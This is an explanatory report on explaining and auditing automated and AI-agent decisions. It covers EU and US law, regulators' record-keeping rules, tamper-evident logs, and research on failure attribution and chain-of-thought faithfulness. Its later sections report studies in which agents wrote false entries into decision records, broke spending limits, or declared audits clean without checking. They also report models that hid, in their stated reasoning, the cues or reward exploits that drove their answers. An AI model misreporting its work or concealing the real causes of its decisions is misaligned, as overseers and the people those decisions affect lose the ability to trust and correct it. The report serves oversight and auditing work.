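In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaches of Articles 22 and 13. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber automatically and temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the Board's summary, but it has appealed against the fine and no court has made a final decision.

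The drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were blocked, and the authority treated temporary blocks as violations too. If the courts uphold its decision, it will support the view that suspending an account someone earns money through is a significant decision. The case is less useful to a pharmacist who has lost one post, because she can still run her pharmacy and write another post, while a blocked driver cannot work through Uber.

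An explanation also cannot make a prohibited decision lawful. Better notices would have dealt with Uber's breach of Article 13, but Uber would still have made decisions that the authority says Article 22 forbids. Meta's plan to keep people deciding appeals over disabled accounts helps it provide the safeguards that Article 22 requires. But if the original ban was solely automated and significantly affected the user, it must also fall under one of the article's exceptions.

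### The refused phone contract

The leading case on what "meaningful information" means is about a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. An operator in Austria refused the contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough. When CK asked how the agency had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that its trade secrets allowed it to withhold the rest.

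An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was too little. The agency disclosed nothing more, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had done enough. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
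- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

To let CK check that this information was accurate, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had reason to worry about accuracy because the score that the agency disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The agency had apparently explained a different result from the one that lost her the contract.

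In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives a person subject to an automated decision covered by Article 22 a genuine right to an explanation of how the decision-making worked and of its result. The main purpose of this right is to let the person contest the decision under Article 22. The organisation must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

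Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court therefore did not adopt the expert's list as the general standard. It did not forbid Austrian judges from ordering disclosure of items on the list, but disclosing them all would not be enough if CK still could not understand the decision. An organisation also cannot refuse to explain a decision because its processing is too complex.

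The Court suggested that in a case like CK's, the Austrian judges could find a simpler explanation sufficient, one that told her how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the operator required 60 points and CK had 52, of which her address contributed 5. If an address in a better-rated district would have contributed 15, she would have had 62 points and received the contract. She can understand that without seeing the formula, and she can dispute the use of her address if she thinks her district should not decide whether she can afford €10 a month.

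The words "actually applied" matter most when the stated reason and the cause differ. The Court held that if the actual assessment differed from the one disclosed to CK, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result, so a plausible account of some other calculation is not enough. This comes closer to requiring the cause of a decision than anything in Article 17 of the DSA. The Court gave CK less help with verifying the explanation. It referred her to her separate right to see the data used, and left disputes over other people's scores to a court or a data protection authority.

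The phrase is harder to apply to an AI agent. Dun & Bradstreet used a formula, so someone at the company could establish how it had produced CK's score. The platform in Case B can describe its procedure (the agent retrieved clause 4.2, read the post and returned a verdict) and the principles it instructed the agent to apply. But the instructions can't establish whether those principles or an old strike caused the verdict. The judgment suggests that "nobody knows why the model did it" would be a poor defence, but it gives no guidance on how much evidence a platform must have before it sends an explanation.

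Varying the input looks more practical. The platform could rerun the agent without the words "back in stock" and tell the pharmacist whether the agent would have left the post up. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change that would have led to a different decision. The Court had personal data in mind, but her post probably qualifies, because EU courts read the term broadly enough to include opinions linked to an identifiable person. If the agent's answers vary between runs, the platform would have to report how often the result changed.

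### Trade secrets and X's moderation notes

Organisations often refuse to explain automated decisions because an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

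X had tried the same defence against Mekić, but in 2024 the Rechtbank Amsterdam held that a general appeal to trade secrets was not enough, especially since he had never asked for the algorithm and had no right to it. X had to tell him which factors went into the decision, in enough detail for him to understand the reasons and contest them. That explanation would almost certainly have been simple, because according to the ruling the system selected posts containing certain words and restricted the account on that basis.

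The court also ordered X to disclose the reputation scores and labels attached to Mekić's account and his data in Guano, an internal system that lists every action taken on an account in chronological order. X had to pay €4,000 for each day it failed to comply. But the court rejected Mekić's request for information about blacklists because he had not shown that he was on one.

X released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out, and appealed. Mekić had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data or face daily* (2026). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal asked for the full notes, read them and ruled in April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes how the court went through the redactions section by section.

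The Court of Appeal rejected X's redaction of three kinds of label. X could not explain why showing Mekić the labels that classified content as unsuitable for work would help anyone evade its systems. Labels from the advertising system revealed only a level of reliability, not the logic behind it, and those from the spam filter were few and partly out of date. The court allowed X to withhold employees' names. It also allowed X to withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could use them to work out how fast X's defences respond. Mekić could see the day of each action instead.

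van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet*, answered questions from the Dutch parliament about the ruling as state secretary for justice. She considered it an application of Article 15 to particular facts and saw no new interpretation in it. She also drew the conclusion that organisations can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

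The notes are more valuable to Mekić than another letter from X would be, because they are part of the decision record and let him compare what X told him with what its systems did. In principle, the pharmacist could use Article 15 in the same way to check her statement of reasons. But Mekić, a legal academic, needed two and a half years and two courts to get this far, over a restriction that lasted a few days.

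### The AI Act and the proposed changes to Article 22

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems and this significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made with the help of AI.

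Few content decisions qualify, because the right covers only the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act. These include recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and law enforcement, but not content moderation or the review of advertisements. The nearest entry covers systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. An agent that removes posts about medicines is not intended for that, and neither is one that removes political posts under a general rule against threats.

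The marketing writer might have a better claim than the pharmacist, because the list also covers systems that evaluate workers' performance. If an EU firm used its agent's verdicts to rate its writers and denied one of them a promotion because of a low rating, she could have a right to an explanation of the rating, but she would still have no right to one for the blocked advertisement.

The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses on this list. Article 86 depends on the same classification, so it is unlikely to be much use before December 2027.

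In a separate proposal from November 2025, the European Commission would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR so that it states when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The new text would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A platform could then more easily argue that it needs automated bans to enforce its terms. Users would keep the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

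The Commission also wants to let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. X argued similarly in court, noting that Mekić was a journalist, was writing a doctoral thesis on automated decisions and might publish what he found. The Rechtbank held that having an additional purpose did not make his request an abuse. X's argument might be more likely to succeed under the proposed text. In June 2026 van Bruggen still described the European revision of the GDPR as something the Dutch government intended to work on.

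### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the general restriction remains only for significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. Organisations may make other significant decisions automatically if they tell the person about the decision and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision is solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement, which is close to the Amsterdam court's test. A British platform that offered these safeguards could therefore ban the pharmacist automatically without showing that the ban was necessary for a contract. She would still have to show that the ban was significant before she could insist on the safeguards.

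The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. California comes closest. Its privacy regulator has adopted rules that let consumers ask a business about the logic of an automated system and how the business used the output to make a decision about them. Businesses must comply from January 2027. But the rules cover only decisions about finance, housing, education, work and healthcare, so an author whose post was removed cannot use them. A creator who earns her living on a platform might argue that a ban is a decision about work, although the regulator wrote that category mainly for hiring and dismissal.

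An American version of Article 17 would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits when laws can compel companies to speak. In 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws that required large platforms to explain individual removals to users. Florida demanded a "thorough rationale" for each one and let users claim up to $100,000 in damages. One federal appeals court found Florida's requirement probably unconstitutional because it was so burdensome, while another upheld Texas's requirement.

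The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) without deciding whether either was constitutional. It sent the cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of services and activities that the laws covered. The majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges posts for a feed. It told the lower courts to assess the duty to explain removals by asking whether the required disclosures unduly burden that expression, a test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements.

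American courts therefore have to weigh the argument X made in Amsterdam, that a platform with so many posts cannot reasonably explain each restriction. The Dutch court dismissed it because X offered no evidence and the DSA has no such exception. In the United States, good evidence of the burden could defeat the whole requirement. Language models make the burden harder to prove because they can write millions of individual notices at low cost, though that cost doesn't include checking that the reasons are true.

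## The decision record that supervisors require

Nobody can check a stated reason without a record of the decision. Regulators make firms keep records of regulated content, but they wrote most of those rules for people who approve documents, so the rules cover the finished piece and the person who signed it off much better than they cover an AI agent's steps.

### Investment advertising

For an advertisement aimed at retail investors, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires the firm to keep:

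- a copy of the advertisement and the dates of first and last use
- the name of the principal who approved it and the date of approval
- if no principal approved it before use, the name of the person who prepared or distributed it
- the source of any statistical table, chart or graph
- a copy of any fund ranking or performance comparison it contains

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets a retention period of at least three years for advertising.

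These duties concern advertisements that the firm used. Rule 2210 defines a retail communication as one that the firm distributes or makes available to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The blocked advertisement in Case A reached no investors, so on a plain reading the firm does not have to keep any of the items on the list. Rule 17a-4 also covers internal communications about the firm's business, which may include the message that returned the draft to marketing. Its coverage of the agent's searches and database queries is much less clear.

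FINRA's Rule 3110 fills part of this gap by requiring a reasonably designed supervisory system. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, says firms may want to consider storing logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which model version they used and when. It warns that "complicated, multi-step agent reasoning tasks can make outcomes difficult to trace or explain". In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert similarly writes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that supervision normally assumes. Neither the chapter nor his post creates new requirements. A firm that kept no log of its agent's runs would therefore not clearly break a rule about logs, but it would struggle to show that it supervises the agent.

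FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes a change that would make those logs more important. A principal must now approve nearly every retail advertisement before use. Under the proposal, each firm would decide in written procedures which advertisements need approval, based on factors such as product complexity and the presence of performance data. The firm would have to keep evidence that it carried out the procedures and show it to FINRA on request. If a firm let an agent clear low-risk advertisements, their records would have no principal's name or approval date, and the agent's log would probably be the main evidence. Comments closed on 11 September 2026. The present rule applies until FINRA adopts a new one with the SEC's approval.

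Firms also have to protect their records from alteration. Until the SEC amended it in 2022, Rule 17a-4 allowed electronic records only in a format that nobody can overwrite or erase. The SEC kept this option and added an alternative based on an audit trail. As Forvis Mazars' *Know your obligations for preserving and providing records* (2022) explains, a firm that chooses the alternative must log every modification and deletion with its time and be able to recreate the original of any changed or erased record.

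### Medicine promotion and the AI Act

The FDA generally does not approve promotional pieces before companies use them, except those for some drugs that it approved on early evidence. When a company first uses a piece, it must send the agency a copy with a standard form and the current label. In the European Union, the directive on medicines requires companies to keep a sample of every advertisement and a note of its audience, method of distribution and date of first use. As in finance, these duties apply to the finished piece. They do not require a record of which reference an agent matched to a claim or why a medical reviewer overrode a warning.

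FDA guidance on AI in promotion could add such a duty, but none existed in March 2026. The agency's January 2025 guidance on AI covers drug development but not promotion, as Eglovitch reported. A company designing its records now should first check whether this has changed.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, a guide from a foundation for open-source software in finance, the logs must help identify risky situations and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Like Article 86, Article 12 covers neither of the two cases. It is still a useful comparison because it starts from what the system did, whereas Rule 2210 starts from the document, and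 an examiner of Case A needs records of both.

### A record for Case A

The following record would let an outsider reconstruct the block. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content version | Draft 3: the original file and the text the agent extracted from it | Whether the agent read what an investor would see |
| Rule version | Rule 2210 and the firm's manual, as in force on 14 September 2026 | Whether the block was right on that day |
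| Instructions | Version 12 of the agent's standing instructions, and who approved it | Whether the firm told the agent to be stricter than the rule |
| Model version | The vendor's exact version name and the randomness settings | Which system to test |
| Retrieved passages | Section 4.1 of the manual, in full, and the search that found it | Whether the agent worked from the right passage |
| Tool calls | The query to the fund database and the figure it returned | Whether the agent checked the return figure |
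| Output | "Block: promissory language" | What reason the agent gave |
| Reviewer | None | Whether a person saw the draft |
| Final action | Draft returned to the Tampa office | What the firm did with the verdict |
| Times | Received 10:02:11, verdict 10:02:40, returned 10:02:41 | The order of events, and whether anyone had time to review |

The content field needs both parts in case the advertisement carries its risk warning inside an image and the agent receives only text.

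The retrieved passages do not show what the agent missed. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated office workflows shared by several agents, gave its auditing agent every document available during a run, including those the working agents never opened. The auditing agent could then tell whether a failure occurred because information was missing or because the agents ignored it. For the same check to be possible in Case A, the firm would have to preserve the manual's whole document store as it stood that morning.

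The reviewer and final action need the most care, because an agent that can write to the record can write something false. In one of Ma and colleagues' workflows, agents handle a customer's request for a discount. In 43 of 150 runs, the customer database misstated the status of the decision after the first round of work, for instance by showing a discount as approved when it was not. In 38 runs, the final email to the customer contained errors about the decision or its submission. In another workflow, agents reviewed a contract and summarised the review for an approver, but the reviewer's identity and qualifications reached the approval stage in only 9 of 240 runs. The researchers designed these workflows to expose such failures, so the rates do not predict what happens in real firms. They are still a good reason to have the approval software, never the agent, write the principal's name after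 she logs in.

The record of a single run also leaves out who changed the system beforehand. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that covers the whole life of a system. In its example, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model and instructions were live that day, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In practice this information is scattered across configuration files, trackers and emails. The proposed trail records approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal attestations in the same sequence as the technical events. In Case A, it could show that a manager approved version 12 of the instructions the week before the block, after a complaint from FINRA.

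Ojewale and colleagues also built a small open-source library that records such events during training and use. It works as a demonstration, but they left to future research whether auditors would use such a trail and whether it would change anyone's behaviour.

### How much to keep

FINOS sorts agents into four tiers:

- **Tier 0:** the firm keeps almost nothing about individual decisions, but documents why. This suits low-stakes work that people check anyway, where a leak would do more harm than a missing log.
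- **Tier 1:** the firm logs inputs, tool calls and outcomes, so that it can reproduce a run in a test environment.
- **Tier 2:** the agent also writes out its reasoning before each tool call, and the firm logs it. FINOS recommends this for regulated activities that require an explanation.
- **Tier 3:** the firm adds full context, live monitoring and cryptographic protection. FINOS recommends this for fully autonomous systems and regulatory compliance.

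An agent that returns advertisements without review would belong in Tier 3. Some vendors hide part of their models' reasoning, and FINOS concludes that a firm using such a model cannot fully reach Tier 3 and should document the shortfall.

FINOS describes Tier 1 as enough to establish what happened but not why. Tier 2 doesn't necessarily establish why either, because it records a stated reason that may differ from the actual cause. For Case A, a complete Tier 1 log and a preserved document store would be more useful than pages of reasoning with no copy of the manual. Cryptographic protection is also worth having well below Tier 3, because it costs little and any log may end up in a dispute.

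### Detecting an altered entry

A log that the firm could have edited after a complaint is weak evidence. Ojewale and colleagues' library addresses this with a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that gives it too. Each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry itself and on the fingerprint before it:

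h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry at position i and h(i) is its fingerprint. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

In a toy version, each entry is a number and the starting fingerprint, h(0), is 0. Each later fingerprint is the previous one multiplied by 7, plus the entry's number, with only the last two digits kept. Suppose the agent retrieved last year's manual, and somebody later edits the second entry to name this year's manual, which changes the entry's number from 45 to 46.

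| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent received draft 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Agent retrieved the manual | 45, then 46 | 29 | 30 |
| 3. Agent returned the verdict "block" | 30 | 33 | 40 |
| 4. System sent the draft back | 8 | 39 | 88 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 30 for the second entry, but the log still contains 29. If the editor replaces the 29 with 30, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the recomputed fingerprint is 40 and the stored one is 33. To hide the edit, he must replace every later fingerprint as well.

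Somebody with full control of the log can do that in a moment. The new chain is consistent but ends in 88, and only a person who noted the 39 beforehand can tell that it is false. Deleting the last entry is just as hard to detect, because the first three still form a valid chain. The firm therefore has to deposit its latest fingerprint regularly with somebody it does not control, such as a timestamping service. FINOS says more generally that an outsider should be able to verify the log without privileged access to the operator's systems. A log that only the operator can vouch for may formally satisfy Article 12, but it does little for the article's purpose.

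A hash chain shows that someone changed an entry but cannot recover the original, so it does not by itself meet the SEC's audit-trail alternative. It also does not show that the original entry was true. If the agent wrote that a principal had approved the piece when none had, the chain would preserve the false entry.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If someone checks a record by running the agent again on the same advertisement, a different verdict would not show that the record is false, for three reasons.

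First, a model usually gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one at random. An early difference in wording can lead the agent to run a different search and reach a different verdict. If an agent blocks a borderline advertisement on 60% of runs, a second run will contradict the first 48% of the time. Setting the randomness to zero helps, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the output. In Ma and colleagues' study, GPT-5.6 Terra was run three times at each of two levels of pressure and broke a shared spending limit in two of the six runs. Repeats at the same level must therefore have produced different results at least once. Another model played the customers, so some of the variation may have come from that model rather than the agents.

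Second, vendors change and retire models. A log that names the exact version is of little use for a rerun once nobody offers that version. Logging only a general product name is worse, because the vendor may have changed the model behind that name without the firm noticing.

Third, the sources change. The fund's return is different next month, and a new edition replaces the manual. The firm can get around this by storing each tool's output and feeding it back to the agent during the rerun. This fails when the agent makes a query it did not make the first time, because the log has no result for it.

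A single rerun therefore shows little, but many reruns on the preserved version and sources can estimate how often the agent blocks the advertisement.

### From the log to the evidence for a verdict

A complete log can be too long to read, and an examiner usually starts from the verdict and wants only the few entries that bear on it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that arranges a log to make those entries easier to find. The tool first uses fixed rules to copy the session's messages, tool calls and results into records. A second AI agent then groups the records into pieces of work and phases, and draws labelled links between them, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". In Case A, an examiner could start at "Block: promissory language", follow a "supports" link to section 4.1 of the manual, and open the original search result. If no "checked by" link led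 from the return figure to the fund database, she would suspect that the agent had never verified the figure.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on two sessions with a coding agent. In one, the agent analysed air-quality data, and the graph connected the reported daily pattern to the tables and plot behind it, including a script that the agent had repaired after it failed. In the other, the agent added a function to a software library. The graph showed that the agent added handling for missing nodes only after the first tests had passed, which is not visible from the final code alone. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers found more errors with the graph, or whether the tool draws the same graph twice.

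They acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a model infers everything above the copied records and may be wrong. The "supports" link deserves particular suspicion because it records the second agent's opinion that a passage justifies the verdict. An examiner could easily mistake this for evidence that the passage caused the verdict.

Ma and colleagues tested a structured auditing procedure on 100 recorded runs, 44 of which contained a failure of the kind they were looking for. The procedure required an auditing agent to report each finding in a fixed format, with the steps involved and exact quotations, and a program checked the report before the agent submitted it. In 80 of the agent's 81 findings, every citation led to a real step in the record. When the same model received only a short prompt and answered in free text, this was true of 42 of its 87 findings.

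The difference is large, but it concerns only how easily findings can be checked. The free-text version also detected a risk in all 44 runs, so the procedure did not catch more of the known failures. The comparison's design also favours the procedure, because only that version had its citations checked before submission. A citation can also lead to a real step that does not support the finding. Another language model reviewed the findings on the other 56 runs for support and rated all of them as supported, but this is one model's judgement of another's work.

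The format did not make up for a poor auditor. With the same procedure, DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged all 44 known failures, while Grok 4.20 Reasoning flagged only 18. Grok's log showed that it missed failures because it declared runs clean before its inspection commands returned results. A firm that uses an agent to audit its agents should therefore keep the auditor's log too.

The researchers then had agents repair the workflows and ran each of the five workflows another 20 times. The targeted failures occurred in 3 of the 100 new runs. All of these runs used a single model. The audits also produced 30 other findings. In one workflow, for example, the repair had fixed the spending limit, but a payment that finance had rejected still went through under another role's authority.

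### Finding the step that went wrong

When a run ends in a wrong verdict, the firm wants to know which step to fix. Researchers have tested how well language models can find that step, mostly on the Who&When benchmark. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the benchmark, which contains records of failed runs in which several agents worked together. People labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Runs from automatically generated systems are short, while those from hand-built systems are much longer.

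| Method | Exact step found, short runs | Exact step found, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best prompting methods in 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on its own | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The last two rows come from *FALAT* (2026), which traces how steps depend on one another instead of asking a model to read the whole record. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar figure, 50.0% overall, for a method that first filters out steps unlikely to matter. That method named the right agent 72.3% of the time, so finding the agent that failed is considerably easier than finding the step. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), many predictions on the long runs missed the labelled step by more than 30 steps.

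Larger models may not solve this. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent improvement with size, and on the long runs, commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

Part of the difficulty is that "the step that caused the failure" has more than one meaning. Suppose the agent wrongly blocks an advertisement that contains "returns are not guaranteed". At step 2 it retrieved last year's manual, which banned the word altogether, and at step 4 it returned its verdict. The failure began at step 2. But *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every feasible continuation fails:

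t* = min { t : every feasible continuation of steps 1 to t fails }

After step 2, the agent could still have noticed the manual's date and searched again, so the failure step by this definition is step 4. But the firm needs to know about step 2, because that is the step to fix. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that labels of this kind are often ambiguous and can require substantial expertise, which also limits what can be concluded from a low score on the benchmark.

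High scores are doubtful too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) argues that the position of the labelled step distorts the results. If most labels fall early in the run, a method that always picks an early step will score well without reading the run. The paper therefore reports only the improvement over a guess based on position.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids disputed labels by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), it inserts an error into successful runs and keeps the runs that fail as a result, which gives 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. But inserted errors may look out of place in a way that natural ones do not. On another benchmark that mixes the two, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors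 and worse on the natural ones.

These results seem to conflict with those of Ma and colleagues' auditing agent, which flagged all 44 known failures. That agent had an easier task, because it could cite several steps and was given the organisation's policies, and it used a newer model. An advertising check is also likely to be short, which helps. Still, a firm should treat a model's answer about where a run went wrong as a suggestion for a person to check. These methods also start from a run that somebody already knows has failed. If an agent blocks a misleading advertisement because it came from Tampa, nobody will look for the faulty step, because the verdict is right.

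### What a complete record leaves out, and what it costs

Suppose the firm has every field in the table, a preserved document store and a hash chain whose latest fingerprint an outsider holds. The examiner can establish that the agent had the right manual and that no person reviewed the block, but she still cannot tell whether the word or the office caused the block. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail verifies the order of events without showing that one caused another.

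Storage is a minor cost for a broker-dealer and a serious one for a platform. If each record takes 50 kilobytes, a firm that checks 10,000 advertisements a year needs half a gigabyte. A platform that makes 10 million decisions a day needs 500 gigabytes a day, or about 180 terabytes a year. Reading the records is harder than storing them. Ma and colleagues' auditing agent took about seven minutes and processed about 300,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per run, so a platform could examine only a small share of its decisions this way.

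The records are also sensitive. The log for Case B would contain the pharmacist's post, her account history and perhaps replies from patients. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping fingerprints and redacted summaries in the trail and the full text in a separate log that fewer people can open. The platform can then erase the post without breaking the hash chain, because the entry in the chain contains only the post's fingerprint. However, a fingerprint can confirm a copy of the post but cannot recreate it. Once the text is gone, nobody can judge from the platform's records whether the removal was right, so the platform should keep the text at least until the time for appeals has passed.

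Redaction can also destroy evidence of what information the agent received. A firm might remove the writer's name and office from its logs to protect staff from surveillance. If the agent still receives those details, an auditor could not tell from the log and would have no reason to test whether the office affected the verdict.

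## The agent's own account of its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the log in Case A may contain the verdict and several paragraphs in which the agent weighs the manual, the return figure and the word "guaranteed". These paragraphs may not show an examiner whether the word or the office caused the block. They are a stated reason, and experiments since 2023 have found that such reasons often leave out what changed the answer.

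### Chain of thought, summary and later explanation

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The model bases each word on all the words before it, including its own, so the chain of thought can affect the verdict. In Case A it might read: "Submitted by Tampa. Return figure, no risk warning. 'Guaranteed' is promissory under section 4.1. Block."

Many vendors withhold this text and send the deployer a summary, such as "Compared the advertisement with the manual and found promissory language." The summary is easier to read, but in this example it omits the reference to Tampa.

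The next day, the marketing writer might also ask the agent why it blocked her advertisement. The model then writes a new explanation from whatever it receives, which may be only the advertisement, the verdict and her question. This explanation cannot have affected the verdict, which came first. To test the explanation, the firm can ask a model that had no part in the decision to explain the same verdict on the same advertisement. If that model offers much the same explanation, the agent's version shows only that a plausible reason was easy to find, as it was for Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers.

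### How to test a stated reason

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches the cause. Researchers usually don't know the cause of a model's answer, so they plant one. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and pick out the cases in which the model switched to that answer. They then count the chains of thought that mention the cue as a ground for the answer:

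faithfulness rate = switched cases that cite the cue / all switched cases

The firm in Case A could use the submitting office as the cue. Suppose it runs 500 old advertisements twice each, once with Denver as the office and once with Tampa. The agent blocks 80 advertisements under Denver, and the same 80 plus 40 more under Tampa. The chain of thought mentions Tampa in 14 of those 40 cases, but in 4 of the 14 it mentions the office only in passing and gives the wording as the reason for the block. It gives the office as a reason in the other 10, so the faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%.

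This assumes that the agent always gives the same verdict on the same text. If it doesn't, the firm should run the Denver version again to see how many verdicts change by chance. If 12 advertisements go from pass to block, the name accounts for only about 28 of the 40 switches. If all 10 citations are among those 28, the rate is 36%.

Each figure applies to only one cue. An agent that always mentions the office in its reasoning could still base its verdict partly on the file name without mentioning it.

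### What the experiments found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they gave models reasoning problems with a misleading feature, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The features systematically changed the answers, and the models' explanations never mentioned them. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the design.

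In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested models trained to reason at length. For their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice exam questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a cue that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the cue, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length and thoroughness are not good evidence of faithfulness. When further training taught models to exploit cues for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

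Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. Five kinds of written cue changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of them. The rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained very little of the difference. The kind of cue mattered a good deal:

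| What the cue told the model | Cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

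An old strike on the pharmacist's account in Case B most resembles the first cue, since both give the model information about an earlier decision. If the model treats the strike the same way, a platform's logs would often omit it even when it changed the verdict. But Young used exam questions and did not test account histories.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Young scored the same cases with two methods, and the overall rate was 69.7% by one and 82.6% by the other. For the professor's opinion, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's cues were more explicit. A firm can compare models that one study tested in the same way, but it should not copy a rate from a paper into its own risk assessment.

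In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a larger replication, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, which covered 30 models. It corrected a suggestion in Anthropic's safety documents that newer Claude models hardly use such cues any more. All ten Claude models in the replication still followed them to some extent. Scoring was a problem here too, because an older Claude model judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning much less faithful than a newer one did on the same transcripts. An automated research system ran the experiments, directed by a human who was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

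For compliance work, the replication's most useful result is that all 30 models were less likely to acknowledge a cue when it pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a model may get a question right on a second try without using the cue. Excluding questions that a model sometimes got right without help reduced the gap to 19 points, but it remained for every model. In Case A, the block is correct under the rule. If Tampa's name pushed the agent towards blocking, this result suggests the name is less likely to appear in the log than if the block had been wrong.

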